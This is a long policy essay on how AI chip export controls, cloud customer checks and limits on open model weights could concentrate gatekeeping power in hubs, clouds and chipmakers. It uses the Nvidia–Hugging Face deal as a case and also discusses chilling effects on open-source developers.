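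A data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 H100s would be over the threshold if it rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, even if it divided those 800 between two linked sites. If it rented out 700, it would be under. But BIS now also interprets an older control from 2023 as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing. On that reading, the older control would cover a centre with only 1,000 chips that rented 700 to the same customer. BIS maintains that the older control always meant this and suggests that violators report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

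The chip seller must obtain evidence of the data centre's identity checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that promised its customers confidentiality could therefore lose its supply of chips even if none of those customers came from a restricted country.

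The checks go beyond ownership. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. So a data centre operator may have to ask a French software firm what it is training and who will receive the result. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, but suppliers who use it must file a report with BIS, and no system that generates new content qualifies.

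The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators have customers declare how they will use the chips, track how much computing each group of related customers receives, and write contracts that forbid resale and allow audits and suspension. A data centre that followed this advice would know a good deal about its large customers' business, though BIS has not required it to inspect their weights.

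The investigation of Megaspeed, a company that began in Singapore, suggests how hard it is to find out who really uses a chip. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and later inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. A cloud provider's sales staff have none of those powers and would usually have to decide within days whether to accept a customer.

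BIS may also have exceeded its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler's bill has passed the House, the Associated Press (2026) reported, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

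### What a limit on weights would add

BIS wrote the November rule to control computing power. Americans can still publish open-weight models, and people in Beijing can still download them. The rule also abolished the Biden administration's control on model weights, which had covered only closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

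National Law Review adds that the new data-centre control does not cover chips inside the United States. A limit on weights would have to cover them, since Americans can misuse models too. It would also require cloud companies to collect new information.

| Measure | What it restricts | What the firm has to find out | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Foreigners' use of American clouds | Who foreign customers are and who owns them | None for identity checks |
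| June 2026 directive to Anthropic | Foreigners' access to two closed models | The nationality of each user | None |
| November 2026 rule | Computing abroad for companies from restricted countries | Who owns and benefits from the data centre's customers, and how much computing they use | About 758 H100 chips |
| Limit on weights enforced at clouds (hypothetical) | Running a covered model without approval | Which weights each customer runs, or whether the customer has approval | Probably one server or less |

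Only the hypothetical limit depends on the contents of a file. A cloud provider could leave the listed models out of its own catalog without identifying anybody. For customers who bring their own weights, it would have to either scan their files, which would expose confidential work, or ask for proof of approval from anyone whose machine was large enough to run a covered model.

### When a firm cannot tell its users apart

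A rule that depends on information a firm has never recorded can lead the firm to cut off all its users. After the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic in June 2026, the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

An internet address would not have shown whether a user was a foreign person under American export law, since the term can include a student in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Corporate accounts make this harder, because the developer may see only that a request came from a company, not which employee typed it or whether the company was passing on a customer's question.

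These were closed models, so only part of the lesson applies to open weights. Anthropic controlled all access, so it could switch the models off and restore them once it could check users. A hub could stop further downloads just as quickly, but it could not disable copies people already had. A sudden order would therefore mainly hurt those who had not yet downloaded the model.

Hubs would also find it hard to sort users, and they would have less reason to solve the problem. Anthropic gave up revenue by shutting everyone out, but a hub that earns a few dollars a year from a model would gain little by building an identity system for it.

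GitHub had an easier task in 2019, when it had to decide which users to restrict to comply with American sanctions. Developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea lost access to paid services and their private repositories. Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, said the company based the restrictions on where people lived and connected from, not on their nationality or heritage. He added that GitHub believed the law did not allow it to warn anyone in advance. Users it had flagged by mistake could appeal.

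Location is a poor guide to residence, though. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack, enforcing the same sanctions, closed the accounts of some people who had visited Iran but lived elsewhere. It later apologised.

GitHub restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after the US Treasury granted it a licence that the company said had taken two years to obtain. It widened access in Syria in 2025, when the US relaxed its trade rules. A government can therefore repair the harm to lawful users, but a developer who lost a private project in 2019 might have waited a long time.

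Throughout the restrictions, developers in these places could still use public repositories, and Friedman pointed out that someone with a blocked private repository could make it public. Openness was therefore a lawful way around the restriction. It would not be a lawful way around a limit on weights, because the limit would bar people from having the public file itself.

### Whether a size threshold would spare most users

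Supporters of customer checks can fairly tell critics that most people could still rent a computer without showing a passport. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes checks only above a computing threshold, set to catch the development of the most advanced models while sparing other developers. The government would revise the threshold as technology changed. Unlike a limit on chip sales, the scheme would let a provider cut off a suspicious customer at any time.

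*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan et al., 2024) adds that providers can do much of this with information they largely already have. They can estimate the amount of computing from how a customer uses the machines, and often tell whether the customer is training a large model or running one, without reading the customer's data.

This answer is convincing for training. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the 758 H100s in the November rule would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with that many operations in a few months takes tens of thousands of these chips, and very few customers rent that many. A threshold could therefore be well above 758 chips and still catch these customers.

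Running a model takes far less computing power. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the compressed 800-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which takes up 400 gigabytes. That server provides about 127,000 units of processing performance, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold, so someone could have 94 such servers and still stay below it.

The amount of computing is no more suspicious than the size of the machine. If the model uses all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), each token takes about 1.6 × 10¹² operations. A million tokens, enough for several long books, would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one sixty-millionth of the 10²⁶ in the training example. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token and need fewer operations.

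*Governing Through the Cloud* does not solve this problem, because knowing that a customer is running a model does not reveal which one. A threshold would still help against very large-scale misuse, such as a hacking campaign that kept hundreds of servers busy, but it would do almost nothing against a few people who could get a covered model's help with a pathogen in an afternoon.

If a government lowered the threshold to a single eight-chip server, the small start-ups and university groups that rent machines of that size for ordinary work would all have to identify themselves. A customer with a smaller covered model, or a more heavily compressed one, might need only one or two chips and still escape the check. To catch that customer, the cloud would have to check nearly everyone who rents an AI chip, which is close to what the 2024 proposal would have required for foreigners.

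## Gatekeeping power in a few firms

A cloud company that checks nearly everyone who rents an AI chip decides who may rent one, and a hub that screens every upload decides which models people can find. Both would be applying a public rule, but they would also gain gatekeeping power, the ability to exclude others from something they need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Size and substitutes

A large firm has little gatekeeping power if the people it turns away can easily go somewhere else. Suppose the largest hub drops a model that gets 10,000 downloads a year there. If a rival hub would bring 9,000 downloads, the developer loses 1,000. If the only alternative is a personal website that would bring 500, the developer loses 9,500, even though the hub that dropped the model is no larger.

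A small firm can also be a gatekeeper. If a hospital lets its researchers process patient records with only one cloud company, a researcher that company rejects cannot do the work.

Hubs have more power over people who publish models than over people who download them, because a downloader can get the one copy they need from anywhere, while most of the audience a publisher needs is on the hub. When the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, it first posted just a file-sharing link, and enthusiasts soon had the weights, but a student with no following could post the same kind of link and reach almost nobody.

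Companies that build on a hub can find it hard to leave. StorageReview describes Hugging Face as a common layer in a fragmented industry, which businesses use to assess models, get datasets and move work from development to deployment. A business that lost its account could find most of the files elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild the routines that depended on the site.

### What the concentration figures measure

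Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), but nobody appears to publish the share of model downloads that go through it. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Nvidia has more than half of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took about 63 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

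| Layer | Figure | What it measures | Where an excluded user could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosting | Hugging Face: over 18 million users and 3 million models | The size of one hub, not its market share | GitHub, Civitai for image models, Alibaba's ModelScope, a developer's own site, file sharing |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: about 63% | Spending on cloud infrastructure of every kind, including ordinary websites and databases | Smaller general clouds, AI specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, the user's own machines |
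| AI chips | Nvidia: more than half | The market for data-centre GPUs, leaving out other kinds of AI chip | AMD, the chips Google designs with Broadcom, chips the user already owns |

The cloud figure could be well above or below the three companies' share of AI work alone. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is probably lower than its share of GPUs, because Google's AI chips are not GPUs.

Some of these substitutes are less independent than they look. Nvidia owns sizeable stakes in CoreWeave and Nebius, according to The Indian Express. Outside customers mostly rent Google's chips through its cloud, so if Google refused a customer cloud service, that customer would usually lose access to the chips too.

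### How enforcement could add to the power

Chokepoint enforcement works best where few firms control access. An agency could cover 95 per cent of users by watching three hubs if those three served that share, but it would have to watch 285 if users were spread evenly across 300 hubs. MacCarthy's case for release limits relies on this advantage. A government that enforced a limit this way would have a reason to tolerate concentration, or even to prefer it. This is inferred from incentives, and no government is known to have protected a dominant hub for this purpose.

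Enforcement also gives the firms discretion, and how much depends on the rule. A hub that compares files with an official list has almost nothing to decide, while one that must judge whether a model is "substantially derived" from a listed model has a great deal of discretion. It could interpret the phrase broadly for a competitor's model and narrowly for its own.

GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit in 2021 and its ban on Nightmare-Eclipse in 2026 show how hard it is to distinguish caution from self-interest. Both cases involved attacks on products of Microsoft, which owns GitHub. GitHub had a plausible security reason each time, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted as quickly if another company's customers had been at risk.

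The remaining parts of the argument are that compliance costs drive out small hosts and that governments can then press the few survivors informally.

### What compliance costs a small hub

Suppose a release limit requires every hub to employ reviewers and lawyers, test doubtful models and keep records, and that this costs $2 million a year whatever the hub's size. The annual cost per user would be 11 cents for a hub with 18 million users, about as many as Hugging Face has, and $100 for a hub with 20,000. If each hub earned an average of $1 a year per user, it would need 2 million users just to cover compliance.

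Real costs would depend partly on a hub's size, since a small hub has fewer uploads to examine. Suppose compliance costs $200,000 a year plus 10 cents a user. The large hub still pays about 11 cents a user, but the small one pays $10.10. That is about 90 times as much per user, down from about 900 times, and would still be enough to close most free sites run by volunteers.

The type of duty imposed on hubs matters more than the split between fixed and variable costs. If a hub only had to check file fingerprints against an official list, software and occasional maintenance might cost $5,000 a year, or 25 cents a user for the small hub. Most small hubs could probably afford that.

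Even the largest hub may find $2 million significant if it has to cover its costs from its own revenue. When the sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia was announced, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had said it was nearing profitability. The $2 million is about 0.015 per cent of the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay for the company. Fixed costs therefore favour hubs with rich owners as well as hubs with many users.

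European privacy law provides some evidence that compliance costs can increase concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. In the first week, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of these changes had faded by the end of the year, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

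The study supports the idea that a new legal duty can push business towards large firms, and suggests that the push may be temporary where enforcement is light. But it concerns websites choosing suppliers, so it does not show that small hubs would close.

A legislature could remove most of the cost by exempting small hubs, but anyone with a covered model would then know where to upload it. A hub with 20,000 users that became known for such models could pass a million users before the law applied to it. A more promising approach is for the agency to run a free screening service for every hub, so that the public pays the $2 million once. Small hubs would then have the same check as Hugging Face, but they would also depend on the same agency and repeat its mistakes.

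### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in early September 2026. The $12.93 billion deal includes a purchase price of about $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion in shares to retain Hugging Face's staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

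Hugging Face had previously been wary of such a tie. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

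Nvidia promises in its announcement that Hugging Face will remain open to everyone. It says developers will choose their own models, software, clouds and chips, and will not need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. It also says the site will keep supporting open models "from every model builder".

These promises rule out the crudest forms of exclusion, but Nvidia could keep all of them and still favour its own products. Commenters quoted by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its chips. It could also place its own models higher in search results or make its chips the default choice. Axios adds that owning the site would let Nvidia see which models are gaining popularity and which datasets customers download. A rival chipmaker that tests its products on Hugging Face might not want Nvidia to have that information.

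Nvidia also has its own models to promote. It has uploaded more than 500 to the site, The Indian Express reports, and has put billions of dollars into other developers of open models. It is in talks with one of them, Reflection AI, about a takeover or a larger investment, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If the Hugging Face purchase goes through, Nvidia will own the largest hub while also selling most data-centre GPUs and holding stakes in specialist clouds and leading closed-model developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

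Nvidia may have good commercial reasons to keep its word anyway. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that much of Hugging Face's value comes from its neutrality. He also thinks Nvidia gains from a lively site with many suppliers, because wider use of open models increases demand for the hardware that runs them. A hub that visibly mistreated AMD's customers would lose some of them to competitors. These incentives would protect popular models, whose users would notice and complain, much more than a small project that helps a rival.

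The Justice Department has been asking about these risks. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". Officials have also asked how Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals, Mint reports.

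The questions accompany a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia had licensed. If so, Nvidia used its strength in one product to sell another, which is much the same worry as with Hugging Face. But nobody has established that it did, and the department often questions companies about mergers it later allows.

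Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the promises of neutrality. He resigned on 12 November 2026 during a personal scandal, and Nvidia appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, to replace him temporarily. Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but the company gave no details about the status of the purchase, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

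For those eleven days, the man who had made the promises to Hugging Face's users no longer ran the company. His return does not make the promises more binding, because a later chief executive, or Huang himself, could change the policy. The Justice Department could make them binding by suing and then settling on terms a court would enforce.

*What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026), published the day after Huang's return, still listed the review of the purchase and reported no decision. Nvidia has also faced an antitrust investigation in France, and The Indian Express expected European authorities to examine the deal.

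### What an enforcement duty would add

All these concerns would exist even if no government ever limited a model's release. They are ordinary competition problems, so the purchase cannot count as a cost of enforcement. But a duty to enforce a release limit would make some of them worse.

If an Nvidia-owned hub had to test uploads for dangerous abilities before publication, it would receive rival developers' unreleased weights and perhaps their test results. Today a developer can upload a finished model and make it public immediately.

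The duty would also give a firm a respectable reason to remove a rival's model. If Hugging Face dropped a model tuned for AMD's chips today, people would suspect a commercial motive. Under a vague release limit, it could say that the model might derive from a covered one. A safe harbour for good-faith removals, which hubs would reasonably want, would make that explanation even harder to challenge.

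A hub could harm rivals without anyone there intending to. In the earlier example, an independent hub that earned $5 a year from a model and risked a $1 million penalty removed it once the chance of a violation exceeded 5 in a million. Suppose Nvidia owns the hub, and the model's users buy enough extra Nvidia computing to add $45 a year to its profit. Keeping the model is now worth $50 a year, and the threshold rises to 50 in a million.

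A similar model tuned for AMD's chips might cost Nvidia $5 a year in lost sales, cancelling out the $5 its hub gains by keeping the model. Any chance of a penalty would then justify removing it. If both models had a 20-in-a-million chance of violating the limit, an independent hub would remove both, while Nvidia's hub would remove only the one tuned for AMD's chips.

Nvidia would have less reason than an independent hub to over-remove models that run on its chips, because it would profit more from the spread of open models. Since most developers use Nvidia's hardware, overblocking might fall overall while becoming more biased against its competitors.

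### Informal pressure from governments

A government that has only a few gatekeepers to persuade may not need a law or an order. Officials can telephone a company and ask why it carries a certain model, without stating the consequences of keeping it. American writers call this jawboning. It requires no published rule or evidence and allows no appeal, so the developer loses most of the usual safeguards.

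In December 2010 Amazon's cloud stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, shortly after Senator Joseph Lieberman's staff asked the company about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. Both explanations are possible, and WikiLeaks had no practical way to find out which was true. It moved to servers in Europe, so Amazon's decision did much less harm to it than if no other host had been willing.

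American courts have limited jawboning but have not made it easy to prove. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court treated the notices as censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. A New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group.

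A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a case about federal officials' contacts with social media companies over posts on Covid and elections. The users who sued had not shown that officials caused the companies to remove their posts, because the companies also had their own reasons to remove them. A developer whose model was removed from a hub would have the same difficulty proving that officials caused the removal. A hub liable under a release limit always has its own reason to remove a doubtful model, so the limit would make informal pressure harder to detect.

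The developer would also have to persuade the court that publishing weights is speech. If it is not, these cases offer little protection.

Huang's return to Nvidia shows how closely officials can become involved in a leading chipmaker's decisions. On Sunday 22 November, President Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang, and the board did so unanimously the next day, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) reports that the board had just rejected Huang's offer to return.

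Trump said he had "convinced" the board, according to ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that administration officials spent a weekend planning and gave the company assurances.

This decision was about a chief executive, not an AI model. The board said it was acting in the interests of shareholders, employees and customers, and it may well have believed that. Trump had reason to exaggerate his part. But the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Nvidia at the time, and the company wanted permission to sell more chips to China. A board in that position has to consider what the president wants even if nobody threatens it.

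If the purchase goes through, Hugging Face would share that exposure. An independent hub does not need export licences for chips, so officials can't use them to influence what it hosts. A hub owned by Nvidia could cost its parent far more than it earns. Suppose that a model brings the hub $1 million a year and that officials hint at delaying licences worth $1 billion in sales. Even a 1-in-500 chance that they follow through is an expected loss of $2 million in sales. Nvidia would do better to drop the model if the expected lost profit on those sales, plus any other expected losses from the delay, came to more than $1 million.

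The companies also influence the government. Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face all signed the July letter against restrictions on open weights, and the administration set aside its toughest options in August. Thousands of small hubs could hardly have organised such a campaign. Large gatekeepers can protect their users when both have the same interests, as they did then. They have less reason to use their influence to defend a model that earns them nothing.

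In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his evidence to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) praised open models for helping researchers examine and improve the safety of AI. He added that whatever the government decides, Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". A company can't promise much more than that, but Nvidia's pledge to support models from every builder would therefore give way to a legal order.

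### Firms already exclude people without a rule

Supporters of enforcement can reply that these firms already use their power without answering to anyone. Hugging Face's first terms of service allowed it to remove anything that gave it "a concern". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool whose parent company Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought, because it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its contract.

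Nvidia keeps a list of customers it will not sell to. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate committee that Nvidia's lawyer put Megaspeed on the list after Megaspeed stopped Nvidia from inspecting some of its shipments, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). No regulator had to approve this. The government did not put Megaspeed on its own trade blacklist until 23 November.

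The reply is correct that enforcement would not create private discretion, but it is less convincing as a reason to add more. When one firm excludes someone for its own reasons, its competitors can still serve them. Cursor, for example, could still use models from other developers. But a legal duty applies to every firm at once, and even when it doesn't require an exclusion, it can give them all the same reason to be cautious.

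Suppose each of four hubs has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a lawful model. If they decide independently, the chance that all four reject it is 0.2⁴, or about 1 in 600. If they all use the same screening program and face the same penalty, that chance could be close to 20 per cent. A shared error therefore leaves the developer with no other hub to use, even though there are still four.

### Reasons, appeals and neutrality duties

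A public rule could give developers more protection than they have now by requiring a hub to name the provision behind a removal, give its evidence and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to give reasons when they remove users' material. Hugging Face's first terms of service entitled developers to much less.

A rule that specifies only what hubs must remove leaves them free to remove anything else. To constrain these gatekeepers, the law would also have to limit when they can cite it as the reason for a removal. For example, it could allow a hub to cite the release limit only if the model was on the official list or the agency had confirmed the hub's suspicion. The hub could still remove other models under its own terms, but it would have to say that it was doing so.

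A neutrality duty goes further and requires a gatekeeper to treat competitors as it treats itself. Suppose a hub's screen gives the same risk score to 200 models, half of which run best on chips made by the hub's owner and half on a rival's. If the hub removes 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, a regulator could ask it to explain the gap. The gap would not prove bias, because the groups might differ in some way the score missed, but it would give the regulator something to investigate, which a single developer's complaint rarely does.

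The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a separate law from the Digital Services Act, forbids designated gatekeepers from ranking their own products above rivals'. To be designated, a company usually needs at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, among other criteria. Hugging Face has about 18 million worldwide, so regulators would have to investigate and make a special case for including it. A hub could be too small to meet the usual test and still be the only place where a developer can reach an audience.

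In the United States, a duty to carry models could conflict with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange posts in a feed. A hub could claim the same protection for its catalogue. That claim seems weaker for a plain file store than for a list of recommended models, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

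Neutrality duties also put hosts at risk if the release limit is vague, because a hub could be penalized either for keeping a model that might be covered or for removing it. With a clear official list, the hub can comply with both the limit and its neutrality duties by removing listed models and treating all others equally.

Several competing hubs would reduce each one's power without requiring a regulator to judge the hubs' motives. The Nvidia purchase may encourage such competition, since Dai expects rivals to invest more in independent repositories. But chokepoints attract enforcers because there are few of them to watch, so an agency would want fewer hubs while developers would want more. A free screening service and a published list would ease this conflict by making it cheaper for small hubs to comply and for the agency to supervise them.

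Competing hubs help most when one hub has wrongly dropped a model that is not on the list. They would not help the developer of a listed model, and they should not, because the limit is meant to deny that model an outlet.

### Hardware controls owned by one vendor

Enforcement through chips could create a gatekeeper that is much harder to replace than a hub. Huang told the committee that Nvidia has developed and deployed a technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent chip smuggling. A company can reasonably check where its products go, and American officials have good reason to welcome the help. The danger would come if a law required such controls and one vendor's version became the only accepted way to comply.

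Suppose that designing a control and getting it approved costs $50 million. A company that sells 5 million chips pays $10 a chip, while a start-up that sells 20,000 pays $2,500. The start-up could avoid this by licensing the larger company's system, but it would then need its main competitor's permission to sell anything. The competitor could raise the fee or delay support for the start-up's next design.

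The vendor would probably also hold the secret keys used to confirm a chip's identity, which would let it decide which chips count as genuine. If the control also included renewable operating licences, the vendor could receive usage data even from data centres considering a switch to AMD.

Data centres would have another reason to buy everything from one company. An operator with Nvidia chips and a working compliance system might have to set up a second system before installing a rival's chips. The Justice Department is already asking whether Nvidia linked the supply of its chips to purchases of other products. A legal requirement could create a similar link without any pressure from Nvidia.

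Lawmakers could reduce these risks by specifying what a control must achieve and letting each manufacturer decide how to meet the requirement. An independent body could hold the keys, and the law could bar vendors from using compliance data for sales. These choices are much easier to make before the first chips ship, because a chip may stay in use for years and a government that relied on one vendor's system to find smuggled chips would hesitate to take antitrust action that might disrupt that system.

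## Chilling effects on open-source developers

Hubs, clouds and chipmakers can exclude only models that somebody has tried to share or run, but fear of legal trouble may also keep developers from publishing lawful models. The loss from this chilling effect is hard to prove and easy to exaggerate, because no firm has a record of a model that its developer never uploaded.

### What counts as a chilling effect

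The legal scholar Paul Freund used the term "chilling effect" in 1951, and the US Supreme Court soon took up the idea. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court worried that critics of officials would withhold statements they believed were true because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. The Court wrote that such critics "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

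Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the standard account of chilling effects. Laws are often unclear and courts make mistakes, so even someone who knows her conduct is lawful must consider that a court might decide otherwise. If fear of that outcome stops her, the law has chilled her conduct. Schauer distinguishes this from "benign deterrence", in which the law discourages people from doing what it forbids.

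Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, finds this account too narrow and its empirical support weak. He argues that people who are unsure what the law allows mostly conform to what they think others consider acceptable. The law can therefore change how they act as well as deter them from acting. A developer who has read about a new release limit might keep publishing models but train them to refuse more requests than the law requires, a change that a count of published models would not show.

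Schauer's definition is more useful for deciding which chilling effects to blame on a release limit, because lawmakers can reduce fear of the law by writing better laws but have much less control over what developers think of each other. Penney's theory is still a good guide to what researchers should look for.

### Telling a chill from its neighbours

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes language models and shares them on a hub. Her uploads stop after a release limit takes effect. Whether this is a chilling effect depends on why they stopped.

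| Why her models stop appearing on the hub | What it is |
|---|---|
| She was fine-tuning a model that the limit covers | Intended deterrence |
| Each upload now requires a six-hour form, and she doesn't have the time | Compliance cost |
| She now uploads to a hub in another country | Relocation |
| The hub rejects her lawful models | Overblocking |
| Her models are lawful, but she fears an investigation she could not afford | Chilling effect |
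| She has a new baby | Nothing to do with the limit |

The hub's statistics would look the same in all six cases. Compliance cost is the easiest to confuse with a chill, since both can involve money. The form takes her six hours every time, and she knows that in advance. She would need to pay a lawyer only if something went wrong, but she may give up publishing to avoid a bill that would never have come. A shorter form would solve the compliance problem but not the chill.

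A university that delays a model for two months while its lawyers read the new law, then releases it, has mainly incurred a compliance cost. The law has a chilling effect if the lawyers conclude that the model is probably lawful, but the university publishes only the paper and withholds the weights because nobody wants to sign the approval. If the review takes so long that the researchers move on and never return to the release, the loss could reasonably be classed as either.

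A bank that stops using a lawful Chinese model because it expects sanctions next year has also given up a lawful activity out of fear. But the bank is a user, so developers are affected indirectly, by losing an audience. If the bank drops the model because its customers dislike Chinese software, the law is not the cause. If it moves from the Chinese company's own service to an American cloud that runs the same weights, it has only changed providers and still uses the model.

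### How critics expect fear to spread

Critics of release limits expect developers' fear to start with uncertainty about which models the limits cover. A volunteer who merges four models may not know whether the result is "substantially derived" from a covered one, and she can't afford the tests that might settle the question. She then weighs the possible penalty against her limited means.

Suppose publishing a model is worth $500 to a volunteer developer, in reputation and enjoyment, and defending herself in an investigation would cost $50,000. If she weighs the expected cost against the benefit, she will publish only if she thinks the chance of an investigation is below 1 in 100. A company that expects to earn $500,000 from a release would still have $450,000 left after paying the same legal bill, so the same rule can deter the volunteer without deterring the company.

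But if the real chance of an investigation is 1 in 10,000, the average cost to her is only $5, and a well-informed volunteer should publish. The law would deter her only if she overestimated the risk, or so dreaded losing her savings that even this small chance put her off. Both are plausible, especially after newspapers have reported one frightening case. The size of the maximum fine probably matters less than critics suggest. Someone with $60,000 in savings can't pay $1 million or $10 million, so the higher figure adds little to her fear, but the threat of prison would add more.

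Hosts can add to the fear through their terms of service. A hub that faces a $1 million penalty might require every uploader to promise that her model is not covered, and to repay the hub if the promise is wrong. A volunteer uploader would then bear a risk that the legislature had placed on the hub.

Much of what critics predicted in 2026 was a different kind of loss from a chilling effect. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, published in July by the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, warns that American developers would be shut out of work that continued in the rest of the world, and that start-ups would have to buy access to a few closed models at prices set by companies that want the restrictions. If that happened because the law forbade the open models, it would be a cost of the limit itself. The statement also cites an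 estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, but that figure covers ordinary software and does not show what a limit on certain weights would cost.

Official security warnings, one of the measures the Open Source Initiative mentions, could have a true chilling effect. A warning doesn't prohibit anything, so a firm that gives up a model for fear of what might follow is giving up something lawful.

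Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, expects restrictions to ensure that the wider open ecosystem develops on non-American tools, and compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that now runs much of the internet. Under this prediction, open models would still exist, but their development would relocate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the consequences for innovation and liberty a greater risk than the security of open models, but does not estimate how many developers would stop or explain why they would.

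### The dispute over California's SB 1047

The best-known argument about chilling model developers was over SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic misuse, such as an attack that caused $500 million in damage. The early text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any others trained with enough computing power to match their performance. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and be able to shut a model down. Critics feared that the shutdown requirement extended to copies other people had downloaded.

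Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, objected that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and that the resulting liability would stifle open-source developers in particular. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that programmers would hesitate to collaborate if somebody might delete the software they were building on. Both described a chilling effect in Schauer's sense, because the people Ng and Li had in mind were mostly doing lawful work.

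Before passing the bill in August 2024, legislators restricted it to models that cost more than $100 million to train, dropped the perjury clause and limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would become responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million, far more than the $1,000 a volunteer might spend on rented machines.

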